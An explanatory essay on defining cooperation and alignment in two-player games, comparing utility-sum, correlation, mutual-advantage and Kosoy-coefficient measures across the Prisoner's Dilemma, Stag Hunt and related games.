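# Defining cooperation in games without the other players' utilities

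## What is a game, and where does a utility function enter a definition of cooperation?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what other people choose. In its best-known example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each pick one of two actions, which game theorists call "cooperate" and "defect". Most definitions of a cooperative action use a utility function for every player, which assigns each outcome a number for how much that player wants it. An observer may not know these numbers, or may know them but have no way to compare one player's with another's. How much of this information does a definition of cooperation need?

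Two players are enough to study the question. We judge the conduct of player B, which affects player A. A's utility function is u_A, and B's is u_B.

### Utility functions and rescaling

A utility function starts from preferences. Suppose B can rank all the possible outcomes, and can also rank gambles over them, such as a 30% chance of one outcome and a 70% chance of another. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if the ranking obeys a few consistency conditions (it contains no cycles, for instance), then each outcome can be given a number, its utility, so that B prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. *Introduction to Noncooperative Game Theory*, a chapter of Shoham and Leyton-Brown's (2009) textbook on multiagent systems, constructs these numbers by comparing each outcome with a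 gamble that yields B's best outcome with probability p and B's worst otherwise. The outcome's utility is the p at which B is indifferent between the gamble and having that outcome for certain.

Money would not serve the same purpose as utility. Most people would take a sure sum of just under a million dollars over an even chance of two million or nothing, even though the gamble pays slightly more on average. Utility also doesn't have to mean selfish advantage. If B is fond of A, u_B already includes that fondness.

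The construction sets B's best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0, but any two numbers would work as long as the best outcome gets the larger one. Rescaling B's utilities, which means multiplying them all by the same positive number or adding a constant to them all, changes the expected utility of every gamble in the same way, so B's ranking of gambles stays the same. For example, if two gambles have expected utilities of 3 and 2.5, doubling and adding 10 gives 16 and 15. Rescaling also preserves the ratio between two differences in one player's utilities. An improvement that covers two fifths of the distance from B's worst outcome to B's best on one scale covers two fifths of it on every scale.

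### Four games

A game in normal form consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a utility function for each player that assigns a number, the payoff, to every combination of actions. A two-player game can be written as a table. Here is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the running example, with A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
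| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player may also randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability for each action, and a pure strategy is the special case that puts all the probability on one action. If A plays the mixed strategy α and B plays β, then A's expected utility is

u_A(α, β) = Σ α(a) · β(b) · u_A(a, b),

where the sum runs over every pair of actions a and b. B's strategy β is a best response to α if no other strategy gives B a higher u_B against α. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player could gain by changing alone.

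In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best response is always to defect. If A cooperates, B gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If A defects, B gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. If A cooperates with probability q, B's expected payoff is 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q higher from defecting than from cooperating, which is a positive difference for every q. So a best response never gives cooperation any probability. The same holds for A, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

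Both players would still do better at mutual cooperation, with 3 each instead of 1. Moving there is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off. A's minmax value is the lowest payoff B can hold A to when A responds as well as possible, or min over β of max over α of u_A(α, β). Here, B hurts A most by defecting, and A's best reply to that yields 1, so A's minmax value is 1.

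The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 follow a general pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised 2025) orders the payoffs from highest to lowest as temptation, reward, punishment and "sucker" payoff. According to the entry, a player needs to know only its own payoffs to see that it should defect, and the conditions that define the dilemma compare each player's payoffs only with that player's other payoffs, never with the opponent's. Identifying a game as a Prisoner's Dilemma therefore requires both players' utility functions, but no way of comparing utility between the players.

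The Stag Hunt game poses a different difficulty. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) retells Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only together, while any of them can catch a hare alone.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Each player's best response is to hunt whatever the other hunts, so (stag, stag) and (hare, hare) are both equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each player hunts stag with probability 3/4, which leaves the other indifferent. Hunting hare guarantees a payoff of 3, which is also the minmax value. As Skyrms puts it, the players need a measure of trust to reach the better equilibrium, but neither has to act against self-interest.

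In Matching Pennies, each player shows heads or tails. If the pennies match, A gets 1 and B gets −1, and if they differ, the payoffs are reversed. The two payoffs add up to zero in every cell, so this is a constant-sum game. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because the loser always wants to switch. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability, and each has an expected payoff of 0. No outcome is a Pareto improvement on another, since whatever one player gains the other loses.

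In a common-payoff game, the two players get the same payoff in every cell. Shoham and Leyton-Brown give the example of two drivers approaching each other in a country without traffic rules. Each driver gets 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. The drivers can still crash even though their interests coincide completely.

### Why the players' utilities have no common unit

Each player's utility function can be rescaled independently of the other's. Suppose we double all of B's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma and leave A's alone. Both players' preferences stay the same, and mutual defection is still the only equilibrium, but the outcome with the highest total payoff changes. With the original payoffs, it is mutual cooperation, which totals 6, against 5 when one player exploits the other. After the doubling, mutual cooperation totals 9, while the outcome in which A cooperates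 and B defects totals 10.

Shoham and Leyton-Brown compare the players' utilities to foreign currencies. If you received both players' utilities in cash, each in a different currency, and knew nothing about the exchange rate, you could be sure that 10 units of one and 3 of the other were worth more than 9 and 3, but not whether they were worth more than 9 and 4. Pareto improvements are the comparisons that need no exchange rate, which is why they play such a large part in game theory.

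An exchange rate between players' utilities could come from outside the game if we can compare different people's utilities. Lionel Robbins, an economist writing in 1932, was an influential sceptic about such comparisons. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, disagrees with him and points out that people make them all the time, for instance when they give a spare concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most. We often get them wrong, especially about people whose background differs from our own, but a judgement can be mistaken without being meaningless. Harsanyi also distinguishes two kinds of comparison. Adding utilities requires comparing differences, such as A's gain against B's loss, while finding out who is worst off requires comparing levels. Being able to make one kind of comparison does not automatically mean being able to make the other.

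The numbers in a payoff table come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of personal preference. *On interpersonal utility theory* (1971) points out that nothing in that theory depends on comparing one person's utility with another's. A definition of cooperation that needs a common unit therefore can't take one straight from the payoff table, and whoever uses the definition has to find the unit somewhere else and defend it.

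### Two ways to do without the other player's utility

"Without the other player's utility" is ambiguous, and the two meanings lead to quite different problems.

Defining cooperation without the other players' utilities can mean leaving out u_B, the utility function of the player being judged. If we remove B's payoffs from the Prisoner's Dilemma, we still have A's. When A cooperates, A gets 3 if B cooperates and 0 if B defects. When A defects, A gets 5 if B cooperates and 1 if B defects. B's cooperation is good for A either way, and an observer can see this without knowing what B wants. But the observer can no longer tell whether B gave anything up by cooperating.

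It can also mean leaving out u_A, which defines what is good for A, the affected player. The observer can still see that B does better by defecting whatever A does, but can't tell from B's numbers whether defecting hurts A. If u_B stays the same but A gets 1 whenever B defects and 0 whenever B cooperates, B's selfish choice helps A. Leaving out u_A seems a much deeper loss than leaving out u_B, which hides B's motive, because the observer no longer knows what helping A would be.

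Which of the two utilities is unknown depends on whose perspective we take. An outside judge may know A's utility but not B's. A player who wants to cooperate is usually in the opposite position, since it knows its own utility and has to guess the utility of the player it wants to help.

### Where a utility can enter

A definition can drop a utility function from one place and let it back in at another. There are three places to watch.

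A utility function most obviously enters a definition of cooperation as the standard of benefit. If "B cooperated" means that B's choice was good for A, then A's utility function, u_A, measures how good it was. If it means that the choice was good for the pair, the definition needs both players' utility functions, and perhaps an exchange rate between them.

A definition can also depend on a player's utility function through an assumption about how that player plays. In Matching Pennies with B's payoffs deleted, if A shows heads, B can make A win by showing heads or lose by showing tails. A's payoffs alone do not determine which B will do. The natural conclusion that B is A's opponent assumes that B plays a best response, which depends on u_B. Any definition that assumes equilibrium play therefore depends on both utility functions, even if they do not both appear in its formula.

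Game theorists ordinarily take the numbers in a game's payoff table to be utilities, which already include everything the players care about. On that convention, a player who knowingly and persistently picks the lower number either has a different utility function from the one in the table or does not maximise utility at all. If the numbers are sums of money in an experiment, the table leaves out what the players feel about each other's winnings. A player who picks the lower sum may then be generous and prefer the other to have the money.

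The third place a utility function can enter is through the label on an action, which is the easiest to overlook. A label is a name, such as "cooperate", that somebody attaches to an action from outside the game's payoffs. The rule that B is cooperative when B plays the action labeled "cooperate" doesn't mention utility. Somebody applying the rule may not need to know the utilities, but the rule relies on a label chosen by someone who did. In the story that gave the Prisoner's Dilemma its name, the cooperative action is to remain silent under questioning. The name fits because silence helps the accomplice and hurts the prisoner who stays silent, and somebody had to look at both prisoners' payoffs to see that. In the driving game, the payoffs give no reason to call either "left" or "right" the cooperative action, and the same is true of heads and tails.

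### Outcomes, players and games

People apply words like "cooperative" and "aligned" to outcomes, players and games. They can judge an outcome by how well A did as a result of B's choice, a player by what it tends to do and why, and a game by whether its payoffs put the players' interests in conflict.

These verdicts fail in simple cases. Suppose B tosses a coin in the Prisoner's Dilemma and it lands on "cooperate". If A cooperated too, A gets 3 where it might have got 0, but B has shown no regard for A. If A hunts stag while B hunts hare, A gets 0, the worst payoff in the game. This doesn't show that B is hostile, because B may only have doubted whether A would hunt stag. Skyrms observes that a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare will choose hare, because stag then has an expected payoff of 2 against a certain 3.

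One difficulty in judging a game is deciding where it begins and ends. Skyrms repeats a Prisoner's Dilemma with a 60% chance of another round after each one, and allows two strategies: always defect, or cooperate until the other player defects and then defect for good. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two conditional cooperators expect 7.5 each over the whole sequence, while a player who always defects against a conditional cooperator expects only 6.5. Two players who always defect expect 2.5 each, and either would expect only 1.5 by switching alone. Both pairs of matching strategies are therefore equilibria, and the repeated game has the structure of a Stag Hunt. Although the payoffs in each round stay the same, an observer who looks at the whole sequence sees a problem of trust rather than the conflict between self-interest and mutual benefit seen in a single round.

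### Turner's question

In 2021 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, asked what information, beyond the payoff table of an arbitrary two-player, two-action game, is needed to calculate a number that measures how aligned the players are. Constant-sum games seem to give players maximally unaligned incentives, and common-payoff games seem to give them maximally aligned ones. Most games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, lie somewhere in between.

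Turner set out some conditions that a numerical measure of alignment should meet. It should be lowest for constant-sum games and highest for common-payoff games. It should probably depend on the players' strategies as well as the payoff table, since incentives can differ from one part of a table to another. It need not be symmetric. If A always cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma and B always defects, A may be aligned with B without B being aligned with A. Rescaling either player's payoffs separately should not change the measure.

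The conditions are harder to satisfy together than they first seem. Doubling A's payoffs in Matching Pennies stops the game from being constant-sum, although neither player's preferences have changed, so the two extremes have to include every game that can be rescaled into a constant-sum or common-payoff game. A game whose payoffs are all the same number is both constant-sum and common-payoff, so it belongs at both ends of the scale.

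The more serious tension is between judging the game and judging what the players do in it. Suppose that B, in Matching Pennies, sees A's penny and deliberately matches it. The players' interests are completely opposed, yet B has given A the best available result. A measure of cooperation could be low here because of the payoffs, or high because of what B did. Some proposals begin by adding the two players' utilities, and others look only at how B's choice affects u_A.

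## What goes wrong when cooperation is defined by adding up everyone's utilities?

In everyday use, to defect is to benefit yourself at the expense of a group you belong to. Turner formalized this idea in 2020 with a definition that compares the players' total utility before and after one of them changes action. This comparison only makes sense if the players' utilities are measured in the same unit.

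### Defection as a gain at the group's expense

Turner starts from a profile, which is a choice of strategy for every player, and gives each player a weight of zero or more. Suppose A plays α and B plays β, and their weights are w_A and w_B. B defects by switching to action b if B gains,

u_B(α, b) > u_B(α, β),

and the weighted total falls,

w_A · u_A(α, b) + w_B · u_B(α, b) < w_A · u_A(α, β) + w_B · u_B(α, β).

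On this account, players cooperate when they keep to a profile even though one of them could defect from it.

With equal weights, the definition fits the Prisoner's Dilemma well. If B switches from cooperating to defecting while A cooperates, B gains 2 and A loses 3, so the total falls from 6 to 5 and the switch counts as a defection. If B makes the same switch while A defects, B gains 1 and A loses 4, so that switch counts as a defection too.

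Turner listed several general results without proof because he thought them obvious. With equal weights, no one can defect in a constant-sum game, because the total never changes. No one can defect in a common-payoff game either, because whatever helps one player helps all of them. A Pareto improvement is never a defection, because nobody loses by it. And no one can defect against a Nash equilibrium, because no player gains by changing strategy alone.

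Oddly, two players who always defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma are not defecting in Turner's sense, because they are at the game's equilibrium. To call them defectors, an observer has to pick mutual cooperation as the starting profile and measure their conduct against that. Turner accepted that the starting profile was a free choice. He had in mind experiments in which simulated agents gather apples and can zap each other with beams. An analyst would choose a profile without zapping and look for defections from it.

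Under this definition, players who are merely cautious can also count as defectors. In the Stag Hunt, suppose A hunts stag with probability p, and B switches from stag to hare. B's expected payoff changes from 4p to 3, while A's falls by 4p. B gains if p is below 3/4, and the total falls if p is above 3/8, so the switch is a defection when p is between 3/8 and 3/4. For example, if A is equally likely to hunt either animal, B defects by making the safe choice. Below 3/8 the switch is no longer a defection, because A hunts stag so rarely that B would usually get nothing by hunting it.

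### Doubling one player's utilities

Rescaling B's utilities doesn't change B's preferences, so it shouldn't affect whether B has defected. But suppose we double B's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma and keep the weights equal. If both players are cooperating and B switches to Defect, B now gains 4 and A still loses 3. The total rises from 9 to 10, so B's switch no longer counts as a defection.

The result is worse when A defects. B then gains 2 by defecting too, and A loses 4, so the total falls and B's switch still counts as a defection. After the doubling, B counts as defecting when it protects itself from a player who exploits it, but not when it exploits a player who cooperates.

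More generally, B's payoffs can be multiplied by any positive k without changing B's preferences. If A cooperates with probability q, B then gains k(1 + q) by defecting and A loses 4 − q, so B's switch counts as a defection only if k(1 + q) < 4 − q. This requires k < 1.5 if A is certain to cooperate and k < 4 if A is certain to defect.

The theorem about constant-sum games also depends on how utilities are scaled. If A's payoffs in Matching Pennies are doubled, the total falls from 1 to −1 when B switches from losing to winning. B then counts as a defector for trying to win, even though the players' interests are completely opposed.

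Readers of Turner's proposal soon objected that the players' utilities have no common unit. If you take some of a neighbour's milk while they are out and leave potatoes in return, whether that is a fair trade or theft depends on how many potatoes the milk is worth, and there may be no market to set the price.

Turner replied that he wasn't trying to solve the problem of comparing utilities. His definition takes the weights as given, for example from a social agreement or a bargain between the players, and describes defection relative to them. This position is consistent, and it lets the definition pass the rescaling test, since anyone who doubles B's utilities can halve B's weight to compensate. But the weights then act as an exchange rate between the players' utilities, so an observer who doesn't know how B's units compare with A's can't set them. A player accused of defecting can also always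 answer that the outcome matters more to it than the weights reflect.

One reader suggested replacing the total with a test of whether a player deliberately chose an outcome that could be made better for one player without making another worse off. This test needs no exchange rate between players' utilities, but Turner pointed out that it misses the standard case of defection. When B exploits A in the Prisoner's Dilemma, A gets 0 and B gets 5, and every change that helps A hurts B. The outcome is Pareto optimal, so the test would not count B as defecting.

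Adding up utilities is easier to defend when the payoffs are money and the players can pay each other. If B gains $4 and A loses $3, B could give A $3 and still be $1 ahead. Economists call a change like this, where the winners could compensate the losers, a Kaldor–Hicks improvement. Under Turner's second condition with equal weights, such a change doesn't count as a defection. But the condition doesn't require B to pay A, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma B has no action that would transfer anything to A.

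### Scoring a whole game

Turner's definition judges one switch at a time. Stavrianos and Turner, in *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), used totals to give a whole game a score for how aligned its players are. They began with two inequalities, which for two players read

u_A(a, b) + u_B(a, b) ≤ max (u_A + u_B) ≤ max u_A + max u_B.

The left term is the total utility the players actually get. The middle term is the highest total that any outcome offers, and the right term is the total they would get if each could have their own favourite outcome at once. Stavrianos and Turner call the first comparison the coordination inequality, because its gap is what the players lose by failing to reach the best available total. They call the second the alignment inequality, because its gap exists only if the players want different outcomes.

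At mutual defection in the running game, the three numbers are 2, 6 and 10. The players lose 4 (6 − 2) through poor coordination and another 4 (10 − 6) because their favourite outcomes differ. The proposed alignment metric, which can never be above zero, is the second number minus the third, or 6 − 10 = −4 here.

If we double B's payoffs, the metric becomes 10 − 15 = −5. The outcome with the highest total also changes from mutual cooperation to B exploiting A. If both players cooperate, they now have a coordination gap of 1, which they could close only by letting B exploit A.

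A score of zero does stay the same when utilities are rescaled, because the metric is zero exactly when some outcome is best for both players. The Stag Hunt therefore gets the same top score as the driving game, even though the drivers always get equal payoffs and a hunter can be left with nothing.

Negative scores are hard to interpret. Matching Pennies scores 0 − 2 = −2, which is higher than the Prisoner's Dilemma's −4, although the Prisoner's Dilemma offers the players a way to gain together. The order depends only on the sizes of the payoffs we chose. An outcome that nobody would choose can also dominate the score. If B gets an extra action in the Prisoner's Dilemma that is worth 100 to A and −200 to B, whatever A does, the metric drops from −4 to −99, even though B would never use that action. Stavrianos and Turner didn't claim to have found the one correct metric, and they expected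 any score for a whole game to be sensitive to implausible outcomes, because it doesn't depend on how the players will act.

### Correlating payoffs instead of adding them

The correlation between two players' payoffs measures how far they rise and fall together across the outcomes. To calculate it, we subtract each player's average payoff from their payoff in each cell, multiply the two differences, average the products and divide by both players' standard deviations. The division removes the units, so correlation passes the rescaling test. It is 1 for a common-payoff game and −1 for a constant-sum game, as long as the payoffs vary.

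If each game's four cells are weighted equally, the correlation between the two players' payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma is about −0.69, and doubling B's payoffs doesn't change it. In the Stag Hunt, the correlation is exactly 0. So by one reasonable measure the Stag Hunt's players are halfway between fully opposed and fully aligned, while by the metric based on totals they are perfectly aligned.

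Weighting the cells equally is an assumption, and the correlation between the players' payoffs depends on it. If two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma always choose the same action, their payoffs are either 3 and 3 or 1 and 1, so the correlation is 1. If they always choose different actions, it is −1. Other weights on the same payoff table can give any value in between. We could weight the cells by how often the players reach them, but if both play pure strategies, they reach only one cell, and correlation is undefined when nothing varies. Equal weights avoid that problem, but they include outcomes that no sensible player would allow.

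Correlation is also symmetric, so it gives the pair a single number that can't distinguish a player who always cooperates from a partner who always defects.

### Separating shared interests from the ability to cooperate

One problem is that a single score combines what the players want with how well they act on it. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) measure the two separately. In a delegation game, each of several principals, such as people, has its own agent, such as a machine, to act for it. Only the agents act, but every outcome has a utility for each agent and each principal.

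In the paper's example, two self-driving cars choose between the Autobahn and a beachfront road. The Autobahn is worth 6 to each car and the beachfront road 2. If both take the same road, each loses 3 on the Autobahn or 2 on the beachfront road. The best average they can reach is 4, when they take different roads. If each car could have the Autobahn to itself, the average would be 6. That gap of 2 is the alignment inequality again, in averages instead of totals.

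Things can go wrong for the passengers because a car doesn't do what its passenger wants (a problem of control) or because the cars get in each other's way (a problem of cooperation). Sourbut and colleagues divide each problem into alignment, which is how similar the preferences are, and capability, which is how well the agents pursue their preferences.

To compare two utility functions, they first put each in a standard form:

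normalised u = (u − c) / m.

Here c is a typical level of u, such as its average over all outcomes, and m is the overall size of u − c. Two utility functions have the same standard form exactly when they represent the same preferences. The alignment between an agent and its principal is 1 minus half the distance between their standard forms. It is 1 if they have the same preferences and 0 if they have opposite ones.

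In their experiments, Sourbut and colleagues used the average for c and ordinary Euclidean length for m. With those choices, alignment depends only on the correlation r between the two utility functions, and equals 1 − √((1 − r)/2). For players A and B in the running game, r is about −0.69, so their alignment is about 0.08. Sourbut and colleagues give every outcome some weight, but their requirements don't determine how much. They considered counting only equilibrium outcomes and decided against it, because how a game turns out doesn't change how far the players' preferences disagree.

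For a whole group, Sourbut and colleagues measure how far each player's preferences are from the group's average welfare, and players with larger utilities count for more. The measure therefore needs a common unit for the players' utilities again. With the same choices of c and m, the collective alignment of A and B is also about 0.08 in the running game, but it rises to about 0.18 if we double B's payoffs. It approaches 1 as we scale B's payoffs up further, because the group's welfare becomes almost the same as B's. Sourbut and colleagues require the collective measures to stay the same only under changes that preserve the group's ranking of outcomes, and doubling one player's utilities can alter that ranking.

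Their measure of cooperation, which they call collective capability, has the same weakness. It is the fraction of the gap between the worst equilibrium's welfare and the highest attainable welfare that the agents close, with an allowance for agents that respond imperfectly to each other. In the running game, mutual defection scores 0 and mutual cooperation scores 1. If we double B's payoffs, mutual cooperation scores 0.86, and the outcome in which B exploits A scores 1.

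The units matter in practice when agents act for other people. Suppose A and B are principals with the payoffs of the running game. Their agents have exactly their preferences, but B's agent represents them on a scale twice as large. If the agents cooperate perfectly, they choose the outcome with the highest total of their own utilities, which is 10. In that outcome A's agent cooperates and B's agent defects, so B gets 5 and A gets 0, the worst payoff in the game, even though both agents are faithful to their principals.

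Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfect alignment between agents and principals, together with perfect capabilities, guarantees only that the outcome is Pareto optimal for the principals. Guaranteeing the highest total welfare also requires the ratio between the size of a principal's utilities and the size of its agent's to be the same for every pair. Their main theorem puts an upper limit on how much welfare the principals can lose. The limit grows as agents become less aligned with their principals, respond less well to each other or cooperate less, and it includes a further term for unequal ratios.

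They tested the theory on randomly generated games. In one set, with about ten outcomes per game, they varied one of the four measures at a time and held the others at 0.9. The principals' average welfare rose with each measure, and alignment mattered more than capability, perhaps because coordinating is fairly easy in small games. The pattern held in games with up to a thousand outcomes, although the theoretical limits became looser. In other experiments they estimated the measures from samples of play. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, since you can't tell how well agents are doing without seeing the outcomes they failed to reach. But the samples listed every agent's and every principal's payoffs, which an outside observer may not know.

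### Definitions that avoid comparing the players

If the common unit causes the trouble, we could try to define cooperation without one. Karpus and Radzvilas (2017), in *Team Reasoning and a Measure of Mutual Advantage in Games*, attempt this for players who reason as a team. A team reasoner asks "what should we do?", finds the combination of actions that is best for the team, and does its own part. This could explain why roughly 50% of people cooperate in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments. But the theory must define what is best for the team, and Karpus and Radzvilas reject the sum of the payoffs because rescaling can change which outcome has the highest sum.

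They measure each player's progress on that player's own scale. A player's individual advantage from an outcome is

(payoff − reference payoff) / (highest payoff − reference payoff),

where the reference payoff marks the point from which the player starts to benefit. The mutual advantage is the smaller of the two players' individual advantages. The team aims for the outcome with the most mutual advantage, provided that each player gets at least what it could have guaranteed itself alone.

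For their examples, Karpus and Radzvilas take the reference payoff to be the worst that can happen to a player when everyone reasons by best responses. In the running game, this payoff is 1, from mutual defection. Mutual cooperation then gives each player an advantage of (3 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The rule excludes exploitation because the victim gets less than the 1 it could have guaranteed itself, so the team chooses mutual cooperation. If we double B's payoffs, B's advantage is still (6 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.5.

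So the measure passes the rescaling test, but it still compares the players, because it treats a tenth of the way along A's scale as equal to a tenth of the way along B's. Karpus and Radzvilas acknowledge this, and argue that comparing how far each player's interests have advanced within a game is legitimate even where comparing their wellbeing is not. But the comparison depends on where each scale begins and ends. Suppose B has an extra action that B would never choose but that would give A a utility of 9. A's advantage from mutual cooperation then falls from 0.5 to 0.25, even though the utility of mutual cooperation hasn't changed.

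The choice of reference payoff can also decide the result. One of their games has two pure-strategy equilibria, one with payoffs of 9 and 10 and the other with payoffs of 10 and 1. The reference payoff they use in their examples is 0 for both players in this game, and with it the team chooses 9 and 10. But the first player can guarantee itself 9. If each player's reference payoff is instead the amount it can guarantee itself, a payoff of 9 counts as no gain for the first player, and the team chooses 10 and 1, which gives the first player 1 more and the second player 9 less.

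To apply the measure, the players need a lot of information, including each other's preferences and reference payoffs. An observer who doesn't know u_B can't find B's highest payoff or work out where best responses would lead, so they can't tell which action is B's part in the team's plan.

Rong and Halpern (2014), in *Cooperative Equilibrium*, come closer to avoiding comparisons between players' utilities altogether. They first consider the most A could get if B always played a best response to A's strategy. In the running game, B's best response is always to defect, so A could get at most 1, and the same is true for B. A perfect cooperative equilibrium is a profile that gives each player at least this much. Mutual cooperation qualifies, with 3 each, and so does mutual defection. The idea is that players may stick to such a profile because they expect to do no better once the other player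 acts in its own interest. The definition passes the rescaling test because it compares each player's payoff only with another payoff of the same player.

Some games, however, have no perfect cooperative equilibrium. Suppose two players each ask for part of a dollar, and both get nothing if their requests add up to more than a dollar. If one player asks for nearly everything, the other's best response is to ask for the rest. For both players to do as well as they could against a best responder, each would need the whole dollar, which is impossible.

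To deal with such games, Rong and Halpern add the same margin to both players' thresholds and look for the profile that allows the largest margin, which may be negative. This gives an even split in the dollar game and mutual cooperation in the running game, where both players beat their threshold of 1 by 2. But using the same margin for both players requires a common unit. If we double B's payoffs, mutual cooperation gives A a margin of 2 and B a margin of 4. The players can now raise the smaller margin if B always cooperates and A defects a quarter of the time. A then expects 3.5 against a threshold of 1, and B expects 4.5 against a threshold of 2, so both have a margin of 2.5. Doubling B's payoffs therefore leads to A exploiting B some of the time, whereas it led to B exploiting A when we maximised the total.

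Even the original version, without the margin, depends on both utility functions, because A's threshold depends on how B would respond. If A's payoffs stayed the same but B now preferred to cooperate whatever A did, A could defect and count on getting 5. Mutual cooperation, which gives A only 3, would then no longer be a perfect cooperative equilibrium.

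## Can a player's conduct be judged by the other player's utility alone?

Measures based on totals, correlations or mutual advantage all use both players' utility functions. Vanessa Kosoy, another AI alignment researcher, answered Turner's question in 2021 with a measure that uses only u_A. It places A's expected utility on a scale from the worst to the best that B could have given A.

### The Kosoy coefficient

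Suppose A plays α and B plays β. Keep A's strategy fixed, and let β′ range over all the strategies B could have played. The Kosoy coefficient of B towards A is

K = (u_A(α, β) − min u_A(α, β′)) / (max u_A(α, β′) − min u_A(α, β′)).

The numerator is how much better A did than the worst B could have done to it. The denominator is the difference between the best and worst B could have done for A. B scores 0 if A gets the worst of these outcomes, 1 if A gets the best, and 0.5 if A's utility is halfway between them.

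B's utility function doesn't appear in the formula, so rescaling it changes nothing. If we multiply A's utilities by a positive number and add a constant, the constant cancels in the subtractions and the multiplier cancels in the division. We also don't have to convert between A's and B's utilities, because the formula only compares A's utilities with each other. Sourbut and colleagues, by contrast, have to standardise two players' utility functions before they can measure how well the players are aligned.

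B doesn't need a utility function. The formula works just as well if B is a machine that follows a fixed list of moves, or a person whose choices are too inconsistent for any utility function to describe. But an observer still has to know u_A, both players' strategies and everything B could have done.

In the running game, if A cooperates and B cooperates with probability r, A's expected utility is 3r. B could give A as little as 0 or as much as 3, so K = 3r/3 = r. If A defects, A's expected utility is 1 + 4r and B could give A between 1 and 5, so K = (1 + 4r − 1)/4 = r. If A cooperates with probability q, B's cooperation is worth 4 − q more to A than B's defection, and A receives a fraction r of that difference in expectation, so K is still r. The coefficient therefore equals B's probability of cooperating, whatever A does, and calculating it doesn't require B's payoffs or the label on B's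 action.

| Game and A's strategy | Worst B can give A | Best B can give A | Kosoy coefficient of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, A cooperates | 0 | 3 | probability that B cooperates |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, A defects | 1 | 5 | probability that B cooperates |
| Stag Hunt, A hunts stag | 0 | 4 | probability that B hunts stag |
| Stag Hunt, A hunts hare | 3 | 3 | undefined |
| Driving game, A keeps left | 0 | 1 | probability that B keeps left |
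| Matching Pennies, A shows heads | −1 | 1 | probability that B shows heads |
| Matching Pennies, A picks either side with equal probability | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The coefficient is also asymmetric, as Turner wanted. If A always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma and B always defects, A scores 1 towards B and B scores 0 towards A.

In Matching Pennies, a B who sees A's heads and deliberately matches it scores 1, although the game is constant-sum and Turner had wanted such games at the bottom of the scale. Turner came to think this score was correct. He concluded that a selfless player can be perfectly aligned with an opponent in a zero-sum game, and that the players are maximally misaligned only if B plays to win. In a 2011 paper on mutual support, Colman, Körner and colleagues describe a doting grandparent who tries to lose a board game to a child. The grandparent's numbers could be points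 in the game or utilities that already include fondness for the child. As long as u_A stays the same, the coefficient is the same either way, so an observer doesn't have to decide between the two readings.

Dividing by the range removes information about how much was at stake. If B can only choose between giving A 3 and giving A 2.99, B scores 0 for choosing 2.99, the same as for leaving a stag hunter with nothing.

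### When B can't affect A

If A hunts hare, A gets 3 whatever B does. The best and worst payoffs that B could give A are equal, so the coefficient is 0/0.

Turner suggested giving B a score of 1 in such cases. B can't act against A's interests when B's choice makes no difference to A, so B can be called trivially aligned. He first described these as common-payoff games, but Kosoy pointed out that the coefficient is usually well defined in those. Her example has the payoffs of the driving game, where B scores 1 for choosing the same side as A and 0 for choosing the other. Turner agreed that he had been thinking of games in which the payoff never varies.

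Kosoy preferred to leave the score undefined when B has no influence over A. We can then describe B equally well as maximally aligned or maximally opposed, so it is natural to include these cases both in a list of those where B did the best it could for A and in a list of those where B did the worst it could.

The Stag Hunt supports Kosoy's view. Suppose B always hunts hare. If A hunts stag with any probability above zero, even 1%, B's score is 0. Under Turner's convention, the score would jump to 1 if A gave up on stag completely, even though B's behavior hadn't changed. B would get that 1 whether B was a friendly hunter who had lost hope or a spiteful one who wanted A to starve.

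Still, Turner's convention has a sensible idea behind it. When both players hunt hare, even an infinitely altruistic player couldn't help the other by switching alone. Vitor, another participant in the discussion, thought this made the players perfectly aligned. It does mean that nobody can blame B for A's result, but that is weaker than evidence that the players are aligned, and leaving the score undefined preserves the distinction.

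### When both players score 1

In 1957 the French mathematician Claude Berge sketched an equilibrium in which each player does the best it can for the other. Colman, Körner and colleagues (2011) define it in *Mutual support in games* as a set of strategies in which no player could get more if it kept its own strategy and the others changed theirs. With two players, B's strategy maximises u_A given what A does, and A's strategy maximises u_B given what B does.

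B's Kosoy coefficient is 1 exactly when B could have affected A's utility and chose what was best for A. So both players have a coefficient of 1 exactly when they are at a Berge equilibrium and both coefficients are defined.

Colman and colleagues prove that a pair of strategies is a Berge equilibrium exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium of the game with the two players' payoffs swapped. In the running game, the swap gives B the payoffs A used to get. If A cooperates, B gets 3 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, and if A defects, B gets 5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better for each player, whatever the other does, so mutual cooperation is the only Berge equilibrium, while mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the original game.

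In the Stag Hunt, (stag, stag) is a Berge equilibrium, and both players score 1. (Hare, hare) is also a Berge equilibrium, because neither hunter can help a partner who hunts hare, but both scores there are undefined. In the version that Colman and colleagues analyse, only (stag, stag) is a Berge equilibrium. Two hunters who both go after hare get in each other's way, so each can always help the other by hunting stag.

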